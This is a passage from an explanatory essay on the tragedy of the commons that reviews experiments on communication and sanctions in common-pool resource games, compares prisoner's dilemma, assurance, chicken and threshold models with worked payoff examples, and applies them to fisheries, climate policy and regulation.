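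That last result probably overstates the value of voting, because groups that choose to have fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Motivational foundations of communication, voluntary cooperation, and self-governance in a common-pool resource* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, 2021) describes a 2015 experiment that avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided which groups could vote. Forty groups of four harvested a shared resource without being able to talk. Some groups voted on conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them. Half the groups of each kind could enforce the rules with fines.

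Cooperation improved substantially in groups that voted on a rule and could issue fines, and it continued after the experimenters took the fines away. Without fines, cooperation improved moderately, both in groups that voted on a rule and in groups that had one imposed. It did not noticeably improve in groups with both an imposed rule and fines. Fines therefore seem to work better when people have some say in the rule.

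Rules imposed from outside can also work less well than talk. In an experiment in rural Colombia, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had villagers decide how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. After some rounds without communication, people in five villages could discuss the problem. People in five others had to follow a rule limiting harvesting to the level that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for anyone over the limit. Those under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. Because inspections were rare, the result is weak evidence about strict enforcement, but few poor countries can afford to inspect a forest more often.

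### Talk when the resource can run out

In the experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, the pool was the same at the start of every round, no matter how much players had overused it before. In a 2010 article in *Science*, Marco Janssen, Ostrom and others instead used a resource that could run out. Players moved figures across a computer screen to collect tokens, which grew back only if some remained, according to the website Cognition and Culture. The six treatments combined talk and fines in different ways, each in blocks of three four-minute periods.

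According to the magazine Reason, talk alone raised harvests by 66%. Letting players fine each other did not raise the harvest unless they could also talk, so the university titled its press release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Fines did worse here than in the earlier experiments, where they reduced overuse before their cost was counted.

DeCaro and colleagues used a similar game with 41 groups of four students. Each round began with 169 tokens, and new ones grew faster where tokens were close together. If a group grabbed everything immediately, each player collected about 58 tokens. If the players waited two minutes and then thinned the clusters in a checkerboard pattern, each could collect about 137.

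The groups played three rounds without talk, three in which they could exchange text messages, and three more without talk. They destroyed the resource in the first three rounds. Once they could write to each other, most groups made their own rules, and cooperation and the resource improved greatly.

Of the 41 groups, 32 abolished the commons by dividing the field into four private plots. Only ten agreed to delay the harvest and only eight adopted the checkerboard pattern, though some combined these rules with private plots. A player who overharvests his own plot bears most of the loss himself, so he has a good reason to wait even without an agreement about timing. He still needs the others to stay out, however, and the software didn't stop them from entering.

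All 41 groups went through the same sequence, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The earlier experiment, which varied the order of its treatments, makes practice less likely to be the main reason.

### How large is the effect?

In 1995 David Sally reviewed 35 years of social dilemma experiments and found that communication significantly increased cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a group that talks cooperates more than about 84% of people in groups that don't.

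Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages. Written messages were very effective for the students who divided their field into plots, but those students could exchange them freely for five minutes before each round and throughout the harvest. Many experiments with written messages allow much less communication.

A newer synthesis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of research with 229,528 participants. Of the nine features of social dilemmas it tested, communication and sanctions (both rewards and punishments) increased cooperation the most. But this evidence comes from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. On a crowded pasture, a herder's best response to his neighbours' restraint is to add more animals, so the average effect of talk may be different there.

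### Why do people keep promises that nobody enforces?

Talk can help players understand the game, and they often begin by working out what would earn the group most, but this knowledge alone is not enough for lasting cooperation. In a common-pool experiment described by Ostrom, Moir told players the group's best strategy. They used the pool less in the next round, then returned to their old behaviour. Isaac, McCue and Plott gave players the same kind of information in a public good experiment and found no effect.

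Talk might also increase cooperation by making people expect it from others, which would be the natural explanation if conditional cooperators were playing an assurance game. But announcing intentions does little by itself. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) reviews several experiments in which players could state how much they meant to contribute but could not discuss it. None found an increase in cooperation, and in one, by Wilson and Sell, contributions fell.

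Hoenow and Pourviseh then tested both explanations with 216 villagers in northern Namibia who played a public good game. Some groups did not talk before the game, some talked about an unrelated subject before they heard about it, and others discussed the game itself. Discussing the game increased contributions the most. It also improved understanding, but the improvement could not account for the extra contributions. Expectations about what others would contribute hardly changed.

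That finding seems to conflict with the evidence on conditional cooperation, the tendency of people to give more when they expect more from others. The villagers already knew one another, so they may have had firm expectations before the discussion, whereas strangers in a laboratory have more to learn about each other.

The unrelated conversation increased contributions too, though by less, so talk must also affect how people feel about their group. Both kinds of talk worked mainly among people who were not already close. This might explain why Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom did not find the usual benefit from talk in their experiments in Indian villages. They argued that people who already trust each other may not need it. In an earlier test of unrelated conversation, in 1977, Dawes and two colleagues asked groups to estimate how many people in a US state had various levels of income, but this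 had no effect on cooperation.

*The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* reports results that help separate loyalty to a group from commitment to a decision. Cooperation benefited either a player's own group or another group, and some players were wrong about which while they considered their options. Among players who correctly believed that their own group would benefit, 79% cooperated after a discussion and 37% without one. Among those who correctly believed that another group would benefit, 30% cooperated after a discussion and 20% without one. Discussion therefore made players more generous mainly towards the people they had talked with.

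Some players were mistaken during the discussion about which group would benefit. Of those who expected the money to go to their own group when it actually went to the other, 59% cooperated, compared with only 32% in the reverse case. Their beliefs during the discussion mattered more than who received the money. Loyalty may lead a group to agree to cooperate, but once it has agreed, many people seem to feel bound by the decision even when their own group no longer gains from it.

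Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, thinks that talk works by activating social norms, and argues against the group identity explanation. Hoenow and Pourviseh conclude from earlier research that agreement and commitment have the most influence. But He and colleagues found in an experiment that talk increased cooperation even when players were not allowed to make promises, so commitment is probably not the whole explanation.

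If people dislike breaking a promise, talk changes their payoffs after all, much as the fear of losing standing does. A herder who dislikes it enough keeps his promise whatever his neighbour does. Talk can therefore restrain him without making him more optimistic about his neighbour, which fits the result from Namibia. If he feels bound only as long as his neighbour keeps his word, he also needs some trust in his neighbour.

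### Where talk falls short

Like guilt, a dislike of breaking promises restrains people less as the stakes rise. Players with 25 tokens broke more agreements than players with 10 would have had reason to break, and even the larger endowment involved small sums, with players in those experiments earning $15 to $25 in total. In *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, Mestelman, Schott and Zhang (2014) write that a major thesis of the research is that talk may be enough to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator. The experiments support this for small stakes, but a fishing company deciding whether to exceed a quota could have millions of dollars at stake.

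Unequal users also find it harder to agree. Suppose one of two herders on the quadratic pasture pays 20 less per animal than his neighbour. Without an agreement, he keeps about 53 animals and earns 2,844, while his neighbour keeps about 33 and earns 1,111. An equal split of 30 animals each would give the low-cost herder only 2,400, so he would refuse it. Both would gain if he kept 45 and his neighbour kept 25, earning 3,150 and 1,250. But the neighbour has to accept the smaller herd, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well he could do without a deal. Equal players can avoid this bargaining by dividing everything equally, which may be one reason talk works so well in laboratories.

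The evidence on large groups is mixed. Balliet found that talk helped larger groups more than smaller ones, while *Institutions and cooperation* found that group size had no consistent effect on cooperation itself. Even the larger groups in these experiments are far smaller than the number of people who share a city or an ocean fishery, most of whom will never meet.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) model how talk affects cooperation in large populations. People meet at random in pairs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and some never cooperate. Even if players can recognise each other, cooperation breaks down unless their patience increases roughly with the square root of the population. If they can also talk when they meet, their patience has to increase only slightly faster than the logarithm of the population. When a population grows from 10,000 to a million, its square root increases tenfold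 but its logarithm increases by only half.

This result applies more directly to trade than to grazing. A trader who hears that someone is a cheat can refuse to deal with that person and keep trading with others. Herders who learn who cheated on a shared pasture can't limit his grazing unless they can exclude or fine him.

The effect of talk may also fade once the talk stops. In the experiments with 25 tokens, groups that talked before every round did better than those that talked only once. Members could not tell who had cheated, but they could see that the total was too high and scold the whole group. Balliet found no statistically significant difference between the effects of talk before a repeated game and talk during it, so regular meetings may matter mainly when the temptation to cheat is strong.

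When DeCaro and colleagues stopped letting players write to each other, cooperation lasted best in groups that had made decisions democratically and relied on praise more than on criticism. Shaming and threats backfired, except in democratic groups. These differences, together with players' trust and acceptance of the rules, accounted for 47% of the variation in how well groups did in the last three rounds. But the groups had chosen how to make decisions, and people who already got along may have found it easier to vote and to praise one another.

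## How can one tell which model fits a given problem?

Anyone who wants to protect a shared resource has to work out which game its users are playing, because talk, fines and repeated play have different effects in different games. The tragedy of the commons is a loose description that fits several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, which is precisely defined.

| | Tragedy of the commons | Prisoner's dilemma |
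|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Two or more, sometimes unknown | Two, or a fixed larger number |
| Choices | Often any amount of use | Cooperate or defect |
| Dominance | Overuse is dominant on the linear pasture but not on the quadratic one | Defecting is always dominant |
| Entry | Newcomers can join under open access | Nobody can join |
| Time | Usually many seasons | One play, unless the players repeat it |
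| State of the resource | Use this year can reduce next year's yield | The payoffs stay the same |
| Scope for talk | Users can usually meet and agree on new rules | Promises alone don't change the dominant choice |

### Would a user overuse the resource?

Which model fits depends mostly on the answers to two questions. Would a user overuse the resource if all the others restrained themselves? Would he overuse it if all the others overused it too? With two players, the first question compares T with R, and the second compares P with S. The example payoffs below mostly follow the values in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025).

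| Overuse if the others restrain? | Overuse if the others overuse? | Game | Example (T, R, P, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| No | Yes | Assurance game | 2, 3, 1, 0 |
| Yes | No | Chicken | 5, 3, 0, 1 |
| No | No | Restraint is dominant | 2, 3, 0, 1 |

If the answer to both questions is yes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if users are also worse off when all of them overuse the resource than when none do. On the linear pasture, this requires each extra animal to cause total damage above 1.

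With more than two users, one must also check the cases where only some of the others cooperate. In a threshold game, as in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice when all the others cooperate or none do, but cooperating is better when the others are exactly one contribution short. Bovens also describes a broader version, in which contributing is better across a middle range of contributions by others. This version probably fits most joint projects better than an exact cut-off.

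### Users, stock, visibility and neglect

It also matters whether the number of users is fixed, because a new arrival can change the game. Suppose each herder on the quadratic pasture can keep 10 or 20 animals. With five herders, each does better by keeping 20 whatever the others do, but each earns 400 if all keep 20 and 700 if all keep 10, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a sixth herder arrives and the other five all keep 20, he earns 100 by keeping 10 and nothing by keeping 20, so the game is now chicken. Bovens makes the general point that adding players can turn a prisoner's dilemma over grazing into chicken, and removing them can turn it back.

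If use changes the stock, this year's answers may not hold next year, so one has to ask the first two questions again for a depleted resource and compare the outcome with what a sole owner would have done.

If users can see how much each of the others takes, they may be able to make their own restraint depend on other people's. Repeated play can then turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though seeing what others take doesn't change the payoffs in a single season.

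Finally, it helps to know whether the resource is overused or neglected. Neglect often suggests an assurance or threshold game, because maintenance tends to need a minimum amount of work. But people who give too little to a public good may instead be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Bovens adds that real tragedies often combine overuse with neglect, in which case the same users may be playing two games at once.

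### Five cases

In the table, "overuse" also covers dropping litter, skipping maintenance work, building weapons and having a large family.

| Problem | Overuse if the others restrain? | Overuse if the others overuse? | Number of users | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littering | Yes | Yes | Not fixed | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Open-sea fishery | Yes | Only while fishing covers its costs | Not fixed | Gordon's open access |
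| Upkeep of a canal | Only if the others can manage alone | Usually | Fixed | Assurance or threshold game |
| Two-state arms race | Disputed | Yes | Two | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game |
| Population | Doubtful | Doubtful | Grows with every birth | Unclear |

Littering is the simplest case, since Bovens's litterers drop their cans whatever others do. But if people feel ashamed to litter in a clean street and not in a dirty one, littering becomes an assurance game. Choosing the right model therefore requires considering shame as well as convenience.

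In an open-sea fishery, the answers depend on whether a person already owns a boat. Suppose each boat's daily catch is worth 150 minus the number of boats at sea. Fuel costs 10 for each day at sea, and each owner owes 20 a day on his boat whether he sails or not. With 130 boats at sea, every owner loses 10 a day, so nobody would buy another boat. But an owner who stayed in harbour would lose 20, so they all keep fishing. If each fished every other day instead, they would earn an average of 17.50 a day, but any of them could earn more by going out daily. The existing owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though newcomers do better to stay out. The fish stock also changes, which makes this a dynamic game. Hardin blamed the loss of fish and whales on countries that defended the "freedom of the seas" and professed to believe that the oceans were inexhaustible.

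Farmers who share an irrigation canal may fail to clear its silt. As with the dykes and ditches in Taylor's example, which game fits depends on how many farmers the job needs. Farmers on the same canal may also have different incentives. One near the source gets water even if the lower stretches are blocked, so he may not help clear them, whatever his neighbours do. Overuse of the water is a separate problem.

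Hardin opened his article with the arms race as an example of a problem with no technical solution, quoting Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York on the dilemma of growing military power and shrinking national security. The arms race involves no shared pasture. In the version that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state has a reason to arm whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If a state arms only because it fears being the one without weapons, it is in an assurance game.

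An observer who sees both states arming can't tell which of these two games they are playing, because mutual armament is an equilibrium in both. The games differ in what a state would do if it were sure its rival had disarmed, which can't be observed while both are arming. Statements of peaceful intent don't settle the matter, for the reason Aumann gave about promises.

### Hardin's own case

Hardin most wanted to explain population, but it fits his model less well than he thought. He conceded that if families depended only on their own resources, and the children of "improvident parents" starved, nobody else would need to care how many children people had. He thought the tragedy arises because a welfare state spreads the cost. In terms of the linear pasture, parents then bear d/N for another child instead of d.

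Sharing the cost of children makes a large family the dominant choice only if parents who pay part of that cost want another child whatever other people do. Hardin supported his case by writing in 1968 that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for some time. Since then, birth rates in many rich countries with generous welfare states have fallen below replacement level. Many parents there evidently answer no to both of the first two questions. Where parents rely on children for labour or for support in old age, the answer may be yes, but the state there often pays for less.

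In *The Real Tragedy of the Commons* (2001), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner doubted Hardin's diagnosis that population growth is a tragedy of the commons. He was more worried about environmental damage that one generation passes on to the next. That problem isn't an ordinary prisoner's dilemma either. Two herders both gain if both restrain themselves, but a generation that restrains itself gets nothing back from people not yet born, who also can't retaliate or negotiate.

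### Climate change as a game between states

Scholars disagree most about climate change. A country pays for its own cuts in emissions, but the benefits go to the whole world. Diekert calls this the tragedy of the commons in inverse. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues consider it a prisoner's dilemma and give the example of two producers choosing between a clean process and a cheaper, dirty one. Each saves money by choosing the dirty process whatever the other does, but if both choose it, they lose more from the pollution than they save.

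The threat of a sudden catastrophe could turn a prisoner's dilemma over emissions into a coordination problem. Diekert describes a 2011 paper in which the economist Scott Barrett argued that this happens if countries know what level of emissions would trigger the catastrophe. They still have to agree on how to share the cuts, but after that no country wants to be the one that causes the disaster. If they don't know the level, each is tempted to emit a little more, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

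Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions or emit freely. A country that emits freely gains 1 and does damage of 2, which all ten share equally, so it comes out 0.8 ahead. Now suppose that every country also loses 5 in a catastrophe once a fourth country emits freely. If exactly three others emit freely, a country that joined them would gain 0.8 but lose 5, so it cuts its emissions. With any other number of free emitters, it still does better to emit. This is a threshold game with two kinds of equilibrium, one in which three countries emit freely and one in which all ten do. The countries can still fail, either because they disagree about which three may emit or because each expects the others not to cut.

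If the catastrophe is equally likely to begin with the first free emitter, the second, or any other up to the tenth, each one adds ten percentage points to the risk. The emitter loses 0.5 on average from this added risk but still gains 0.3 overall by emitting, while each of the others loses 0.7, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. But if each country would lose 10 in the catastrophe instead of 5, the emitter would expect to lose 1 from the added risk, and it would cut its emissions whatever the others did. Uncertainty restores the prisoner's dilemma only if the disaster is not too severe.

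According to *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), DeCanio and Fremstad showed in a 2013 article that climate talks between two players could be a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, a coordination game or a game with no conflict, depending on the payoffs. They concluded that when countries think the risks are high, a coordination game describes the talks better.

Carrozzo Magli and colleagues reply that coordination could emerge only once the accumulated damage is so great that a few more defections would cause a collapse. It could emerge earlier if countries looked far enough ahead to sustain cooperation through repeated play. They take the failure of climate agreements from Rio de Janeiro in 1992 to Madrid in 2019 as a sign that countries don't look that far ahead.

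That record fits a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game among distrustful countries equally well. The stronger argument against Barrett's coordination game is that governments don't know exactly where the dangerous thresholds lie, and by his own analysis, coordination depends on knowing this.

Repeated play also works differently when pollution accumulates. In a scheme by Heitzig and colleagues that Diekert reviews, a country that misses its target must take on part of the others' cuts in the next period. But their model gives emission cuts the same value in every period, whatever happened before. Mason, Polasky and Tarui included the build-up of pollution and found that countries could enforce cooperation themselves only under certain conditions, such as discounting the future neither too much nor too little.

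### Conflict within countries

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) use quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites to argue that conflict within countries, rather than free-riding between states, explains climate policy. Emissions cuts hurt some industries and regions and help others, and a government's policy depends on which side has more power.

They test two predictions that they attribute to the collective action model, which are that countries will base their policies on what others do and that they will do nothing without an agreement to limit free-riding. They find little support for either. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the tests provide no evidence about free-riding.

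Both pasture models support Kennard and Schnakenberg on this point. On the linear pasture, a herder ignores what his neighbours do, so a government that ignores other countries' policies may well be in a prisoner's dilemma. On the quadratic pasture, two herders without an agreement keep 40 animals each, although each would keep 60 if he were alone. Governments that show some restraint without a treaty can therefore still be free-riding.

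Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) turn to the evidence in *Reply*, whose subtitle refers to the "persistent absence of empirical evidence for free-riding". This fairly challenges anyone who takes the model for granted, but a lack of evidence for the model does not show that it is false.

Newer studies test whether countries do more or less when others act. Crowding predicts that they do less, as on the quadratic pasture. A strict prisoner's dilemma and a purely domestic conflict both predict no response. An assurance game predicts that they do more.

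*From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) compared the targets that countries set under the 2015 Paris Agreement with those they submitted at Glasgow in 2021. Countries were more willing to strengthen their targets if their partners in international organisations had set strong ones earlier. Rowan found no evidence that trade ties undermined cooperation, as they might if countries tried to undercut competitors that accepted stricter rules.

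Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found a similar pattern in climate laws from 1990 to 2024. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing one the next year was about 12 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on whether the estimate allowed for each country's own trend. US elections provide another test, because if countries free-ride, they should do less after the US elects a president who promises climate action. However, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points after Joe Biden's victory in 2020, from an average of about 12%. There was no clear change after Donald Trump's victory in 2016.

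These results count against the idea that countries mainly do less when others act. But they are correlations, as Melnick says, and a shared cause, such as a fall in the price of solar panels, could lead many countries to act at once. The 2020 estimate also uses data from about four years on either side of the election, including the pandemic, although it holds up when Melnick adjusts for trends.

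The pattern also does not show that free-riding is absent. In Melnick's model, one country's effort makes further cuts less valuable to the next country, which gives it a reason to free-ride. But that effort also suggests that the first country expects green policy to pay off, which encourages the second to act. Countries' efforts rise together when this optimism outweighs the risk of investing in policies that might fail, even though a weaker incentive to free-ride remains.

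Houser, Larsen and Greenstone compare pledges instead of laws and find that the rest of the world has pledged cuts 2.5 to 10.8 times as large as those of the US. This ratio does not show how much of the total the US pledges caused, because the rest of the world emits far more and would have pledged larger cuts in any case.

Public opinion offers less support for an assurance game. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased public support in other countries, even though a promise to act if others do is the natural offer in an assurance game.

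Most of this evidence concerns pledges and laws, which may not reduce emissions. In *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*, Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) call the agreement's results mixed and find persistent gaps in both ambition and outcomes. A country can raise its target to match its partners' and still free-ride by missing it.

Domestic conflict and free-riding can also both be real, because conflict within a country helps determine its government's payoffs, and those payoffs determine which game it plays with other governments. Suppose the government of one of the ten countries above also counts the harm that dirty air does to its own citizens, and puts it at 0.9. It would gain 0.8 by emitting freely and lose 0.9, so it cuts emissions whatever others do. If the coal industry persuades the next government to ignore that harm, emitting freely becomes its dominant strategy again. The other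 nine countries may have different payoffs, so the ten may not all be playing the same game.

### Payoffs that nobody sees and games that change

Answering the first two questions requires knowing what users would do in situations that may never arise. No country has seen all the others cut their emissions, so nobody has observed whether a country would then cut its own. Asking users doesn't solve the problem, because a free-rider has good reason to claim that he is only waiting for others to act. Experimenters can set the money payoffs in a laboratory, but they can't control how much guilt or pride a player feels.

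A change in circumstances can sometimes help show which model fits. If users cut back once they can verify that others have done so, and nobody punishes those who don't, they were probably in an assurance game. If they take more instead, crowding or chicken is more likely. But the change has to come from outside, as with a new way of measuring catches. Users who all cut back at the same time may be responding to a lower price for fish.

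The model that fits a problem can also change over time. Hardin recalled his grandfather saying that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, which was nearly true when few people lived along the rivers. Suppose ten households each save 1 by dumping waste in a stream and share the damage equally. While the stream can still clean itself, each household's waste does only 0.5 of damage in total, and all ten are better off dumping. Once more people live upstream and the same waste does 2 of damage, the households are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the damage reaches 12, a household loses 1.2 by dumping and saves only 1, so each stops without any agreement.

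## How does the choice of model shape policy?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a herder has little reason to keep a promise to limit his grazing unless someone can punish him for breaking it. People who see every commons this way usually conclude that a government must control the resource or divide it into private property.

Hardin recommended both private property and government intervention. Private property can protect a pasture, but nobody can fence air or flowing water, so he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it. He thought private property could even encourage pollution, because a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream often thinks he has a right to muddy it.

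Hardin had little faith in appeals to conscience. He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that nobody tries to stop him just by appealing to his sense of responsibility. The alternative, coercion, can be as mild as a parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but charges them for it. The only kind of coercion Hardin recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

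Herders in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to vote for a fine on adding an animal. On the linear pasture with ten herders and damage of 2, each ends up with nothing if all of them add one. A herder gains 0.8 by adding an animal, so a fine of 1 would turn that gain into a loss of 0.2. They would all hold back and keep 1 each, and nobody would pay the fine.

Ostrom quotes two writers who went further. William Ophuls saw no escape from the tragedy without a government with major coercive powers, and Robert J. Smith called private property "the only way" to avoid it. She points out that they can't both be right. They start from the same model, so something else must explain why they disagree. If overuse is the dominant strategy and the herders meet only once, somebody has to change the payoffs, but a government, a landlord or the herders themselves could collect the fine of 1. *Why Coining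 Too Good a Phrase Can Be Dangerous* argues that authors typically cite Hardin for his alarming phrase and then attach it to whatever solution they already favour.

Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now held that a managed commons may work or fail, and that ruin is inevitable only in an unmanaged one. But he still recognised only two kinds of management, socialism and private enterprise, and the fishing rota at Alanya doesn't fit either category.

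### Remedies for other games

In an assurance game, people need a guarantee more than a threat. In the village where a herder who alone overuses the pasture loses standing worth 250 to him, he earns 1,500 if he restrains himself and his neighbour doesn't, compared with 1,600 if both overuse. If the council promised 150 to anyone who restrains himself while his neighbour overuses, he would get 1,650 instead of 1,500, and would do better by restraining himself whatever his neighbour does. Both would then restrain themselves, so the council would never have to pay.

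The same promise would fail if overusers lost no standing, because a herder could then earn 2,000 by overusing alone. Each herder would overuse if the other held back, but would hold back and accept the council's 150 if the other overused. The guarantee would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, and the council would pay 150 every year to whichever herder held back.

Publishing the size of each herd can also have opposite effects in different models. In an assurance game, it may reassure people that others are keeping the agreement. On the quadratic pasture, a herder who learns that his only neighbour keeps just 30 animals does best to keep 45.

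In a game of chicken, deciding who gets which share can be enough. Taylor's fishery supports two users but not three, so a village could draw lots for two licences each year. The third fisher would have little reason to fish illegally, because his catch would not cover his costs. Assigned shares work less well if two herders can each keep 30 or 55 animals and the village wants both to keep 30. Either herder would gain 125 by keeping 55, so the village would also need a fine of more than 125.

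### Taxes, quotas and entry on a crowded pasture

For a crowded resource, economists often recommend a corrective tax equal to the harm that each additional animal does to other people's herds. When two herders keep 30 animals each, one more animal lowers the value of each of the neighbour's 30 animals by about 1, so the tax is 30. After tax, each animal is worth 90 minus the total number grazing, and each herder keeps 30 animals instead of 40.

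| Herders | Animals without a tax | Tax per animal that reduces the total to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 48 |
| 10 | about 109 | 54 |
| Open access | 120 | 60 |

The two herders would probably oppose this tax unless they got the money back. Each would pay 900 and keep 900, compared with the 1,600 he earned before. If the village returned a fixed 900 to each herder, each would have 1,800. But if it split whatever it collected between them, each would get back half of his own tax, and the rate would have to be 60 to have the same effect.

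In *A Free Lunch in the Commons*, Kotchen and Salant (2009) derive conditions under which a tax makes every user better off even if the government keeps all the money. The quadratic pasture does not meet these conditions, because a herder's earnings after tax always fall as the tax rises.

Setting a corrective tax also requires more knowledge than setting a fine in a prisoner's dilemma. On the linear pasture with ten herders, any fine above 0.8 stops them from adding animals. On the quadratic pasture, a tax of 60 on two herders would reduce the herd to 40, and the pasture would yield 3,200, the same as with no tax. An official who thinks of overuse as a yes-or-no choice could easily set the tax too high.

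A quota of 30 animals each would also bring the herd down to 60, and the herders would keep all the money. But each would gain by exceeding his quota, so the expected fine for an extra animal has to be about 30. If the chance of inspection is one in sixteen, the fine itself has to be about 480, eight times what the animal is worth. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, model a government that limits harvests while users decide whether to risk cheating. How well the limits protect the resource then depends on monitoring as well as the law.

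Quotas for each herder don't work if anyone may join. Four herders with 30 animals each would fill the pasture with 120 animals worth nothing, so the village also has to limit the total or the number of herders. A tax of 60 per animal would hold the total at 60 even with free entry, although the tax collector would receive all 3,600. Someone who models the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, which has a fixed number of players, may overlook the problem of new herders joining.

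Many fisheries now combine a limit on the total catch with individual quotas that fishers can sell. In a 2008 article in *Science*, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, fisheries with such quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. However, governments don't assign quotas at random, and a fishery with good monitoring may be more likely both to adopt them and to survive. The researchers tried to allow for such differences. They also judged collapse by the size of the catch, which is only a rough guide to how many fish remain.

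### When the regulator makes mistakes

Ostrom used her two-herder meadow to show how much central control depends on information. A herder's payoff is 11 for overusing the meadow alone, 10 when both show restraint, 0 when both overuse it, and −1 for showing restraint alone. A fine of 2 imposed on every overuser and no one else makes restraint the dominant strategy, because it cuts the payoff from overusing alone to 9 and the payoff from mutual overuse to −2.

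Real inspectors make mistakes. Let y be the chance that the agency fines a herder who overuses the meadow, and x the chance that it wrongly fines one who doesn't. The table shows what a herder can expect.

| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour overuses |
|---|---|---|
| Herder restrains | 10 − 2x | −1 − 2x |
| Herder overuses | 11 − 2y | −2y |

In both columns, restraint changes his expected payoff by

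2(y − x) − 1

so it is dominant only if y − x is above 0.5. An agency that never fines the innocent has to catch more than half of the overusers. One that is equally reliable with the guilty and the innocent has to be right more than 75% of the time. In Ostrom's example it is right only 70% of the time, so both herders overuse the meadow and expect to lose 1.4 each. They would have been better off without the agency.

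This result depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of F, restraint is dominant if F(y − x) is above 1, so an agency that is right 70% of the time could succeed with a fine of 3. Both herders would then restrain themselves and expect 9.1 each after wrongful fines. But herders may not tolerate an agency that fines innocent people 30% of the time, and no fine works if the agency does no better than chance. Ostrom adds that advocates of central control rarely consider what the agency costs to run.

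### Herders who hire their own enforcer

In Ostrom's alternative, the herders can change the terms they face, which the two prisoners cannot do. They write a contract and pay someone to enforce it. They negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow, and the contract takes effect only if both agree. Each would veto a contract that gave them less than half the grass or charged them more than half the enforcer's fee, so each earns 10 minus half the fee. If half the fee came to 10 or more, they would refuse the contract and be no worse off than before. If several arbitrators offered to enforce the contract, the herders could choose the cheapest.

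The comparison is somewhat unfair to the state, because the contract's arbitrator never makes a mistake. If he imposed a fine of 2 and was right only 70% of the time, the herders would overuse the meadow under their own contract too. Ostrom's case for the contract therefore depends on her claim that the herders know the meadow, watch one another and have a reason to report cheating. This is plausible for two neighbours, but game theory can't show that it is true of a particular group. In a large group, a herder could also refuse to sign unless he got better terms.

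The fishers at Alanya seem to know more than any official could. In the early 1970s, competition for fishing sites there sometimes led to violence and made fishing more expensive. Members of a local cooperative, which included about half the fishers, began trying out ways to allot the sites and took more than ten years to arrive at the present rota. They had to space the sites so that nets at one would not block fish from the next. Ostrom thinks government officials could not have done this without fishing there full time. Few people have broken the rules, and the fishers have dealt with those few easily at the coffeehouse.

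The state still plays a part. Only licensed fishers can join the rota, national law gives cooperatives a say in local arrangements, and the fishers leave their signed list of sites with the mayor and the police each year.

Alanya's rota looks more like a remedy for the game of chicken than for a prisoner's dilemma. When two boats want the same site, both lose if neither gives way, and the rota settles whose turn it is. But it doesn't limit how much each boat catches. Alanya is therefore good evidence that users can divide a resource peacefully, but weaker evidence that they can agree to take less.

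Local control sometimes fails. Ostrom's account of Alanya uses research by Fikret Berkes, who also studied Bodrum, another Turkish fishing town. There, small boats, trawlers, sport fishers and charter boats competed for the same fish without agreeing on rules like Alanya's. Ostrom accepts that some groups may need outside help, for example because members don't trust one another or because powerful people profit from the way things are.

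### Mistaking common property for open access

Ostrom warns that officials may overlook an agreement that users enforce among themselves and treat a managed resource as if it had no rules. Runge describes such a mistake in Botswana, relying largely on research by the rural sociologist Robert Hitchcock. Chiefs traditionally held the land in trust for their people, and overseers decided how close together herders could keep their cattle posts. Anyone who wanted to dig a well needed permission from the overseer and the other users, who could refuse if they thought the area was already overgrazed. British visitors in the nineteenth century saw no such system, and in 1978 a local land board still thought that some of the boundaries might not exist.

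In 1975 the government announced a new grazing policy. It argued in its white paper that "no one has an incentive to control grazing" unless livestock are tied to particular areas, and proposed leasing and fencing commercial ranches. Official maps showed large areas as unused, although hunting and gathering groups lived there.

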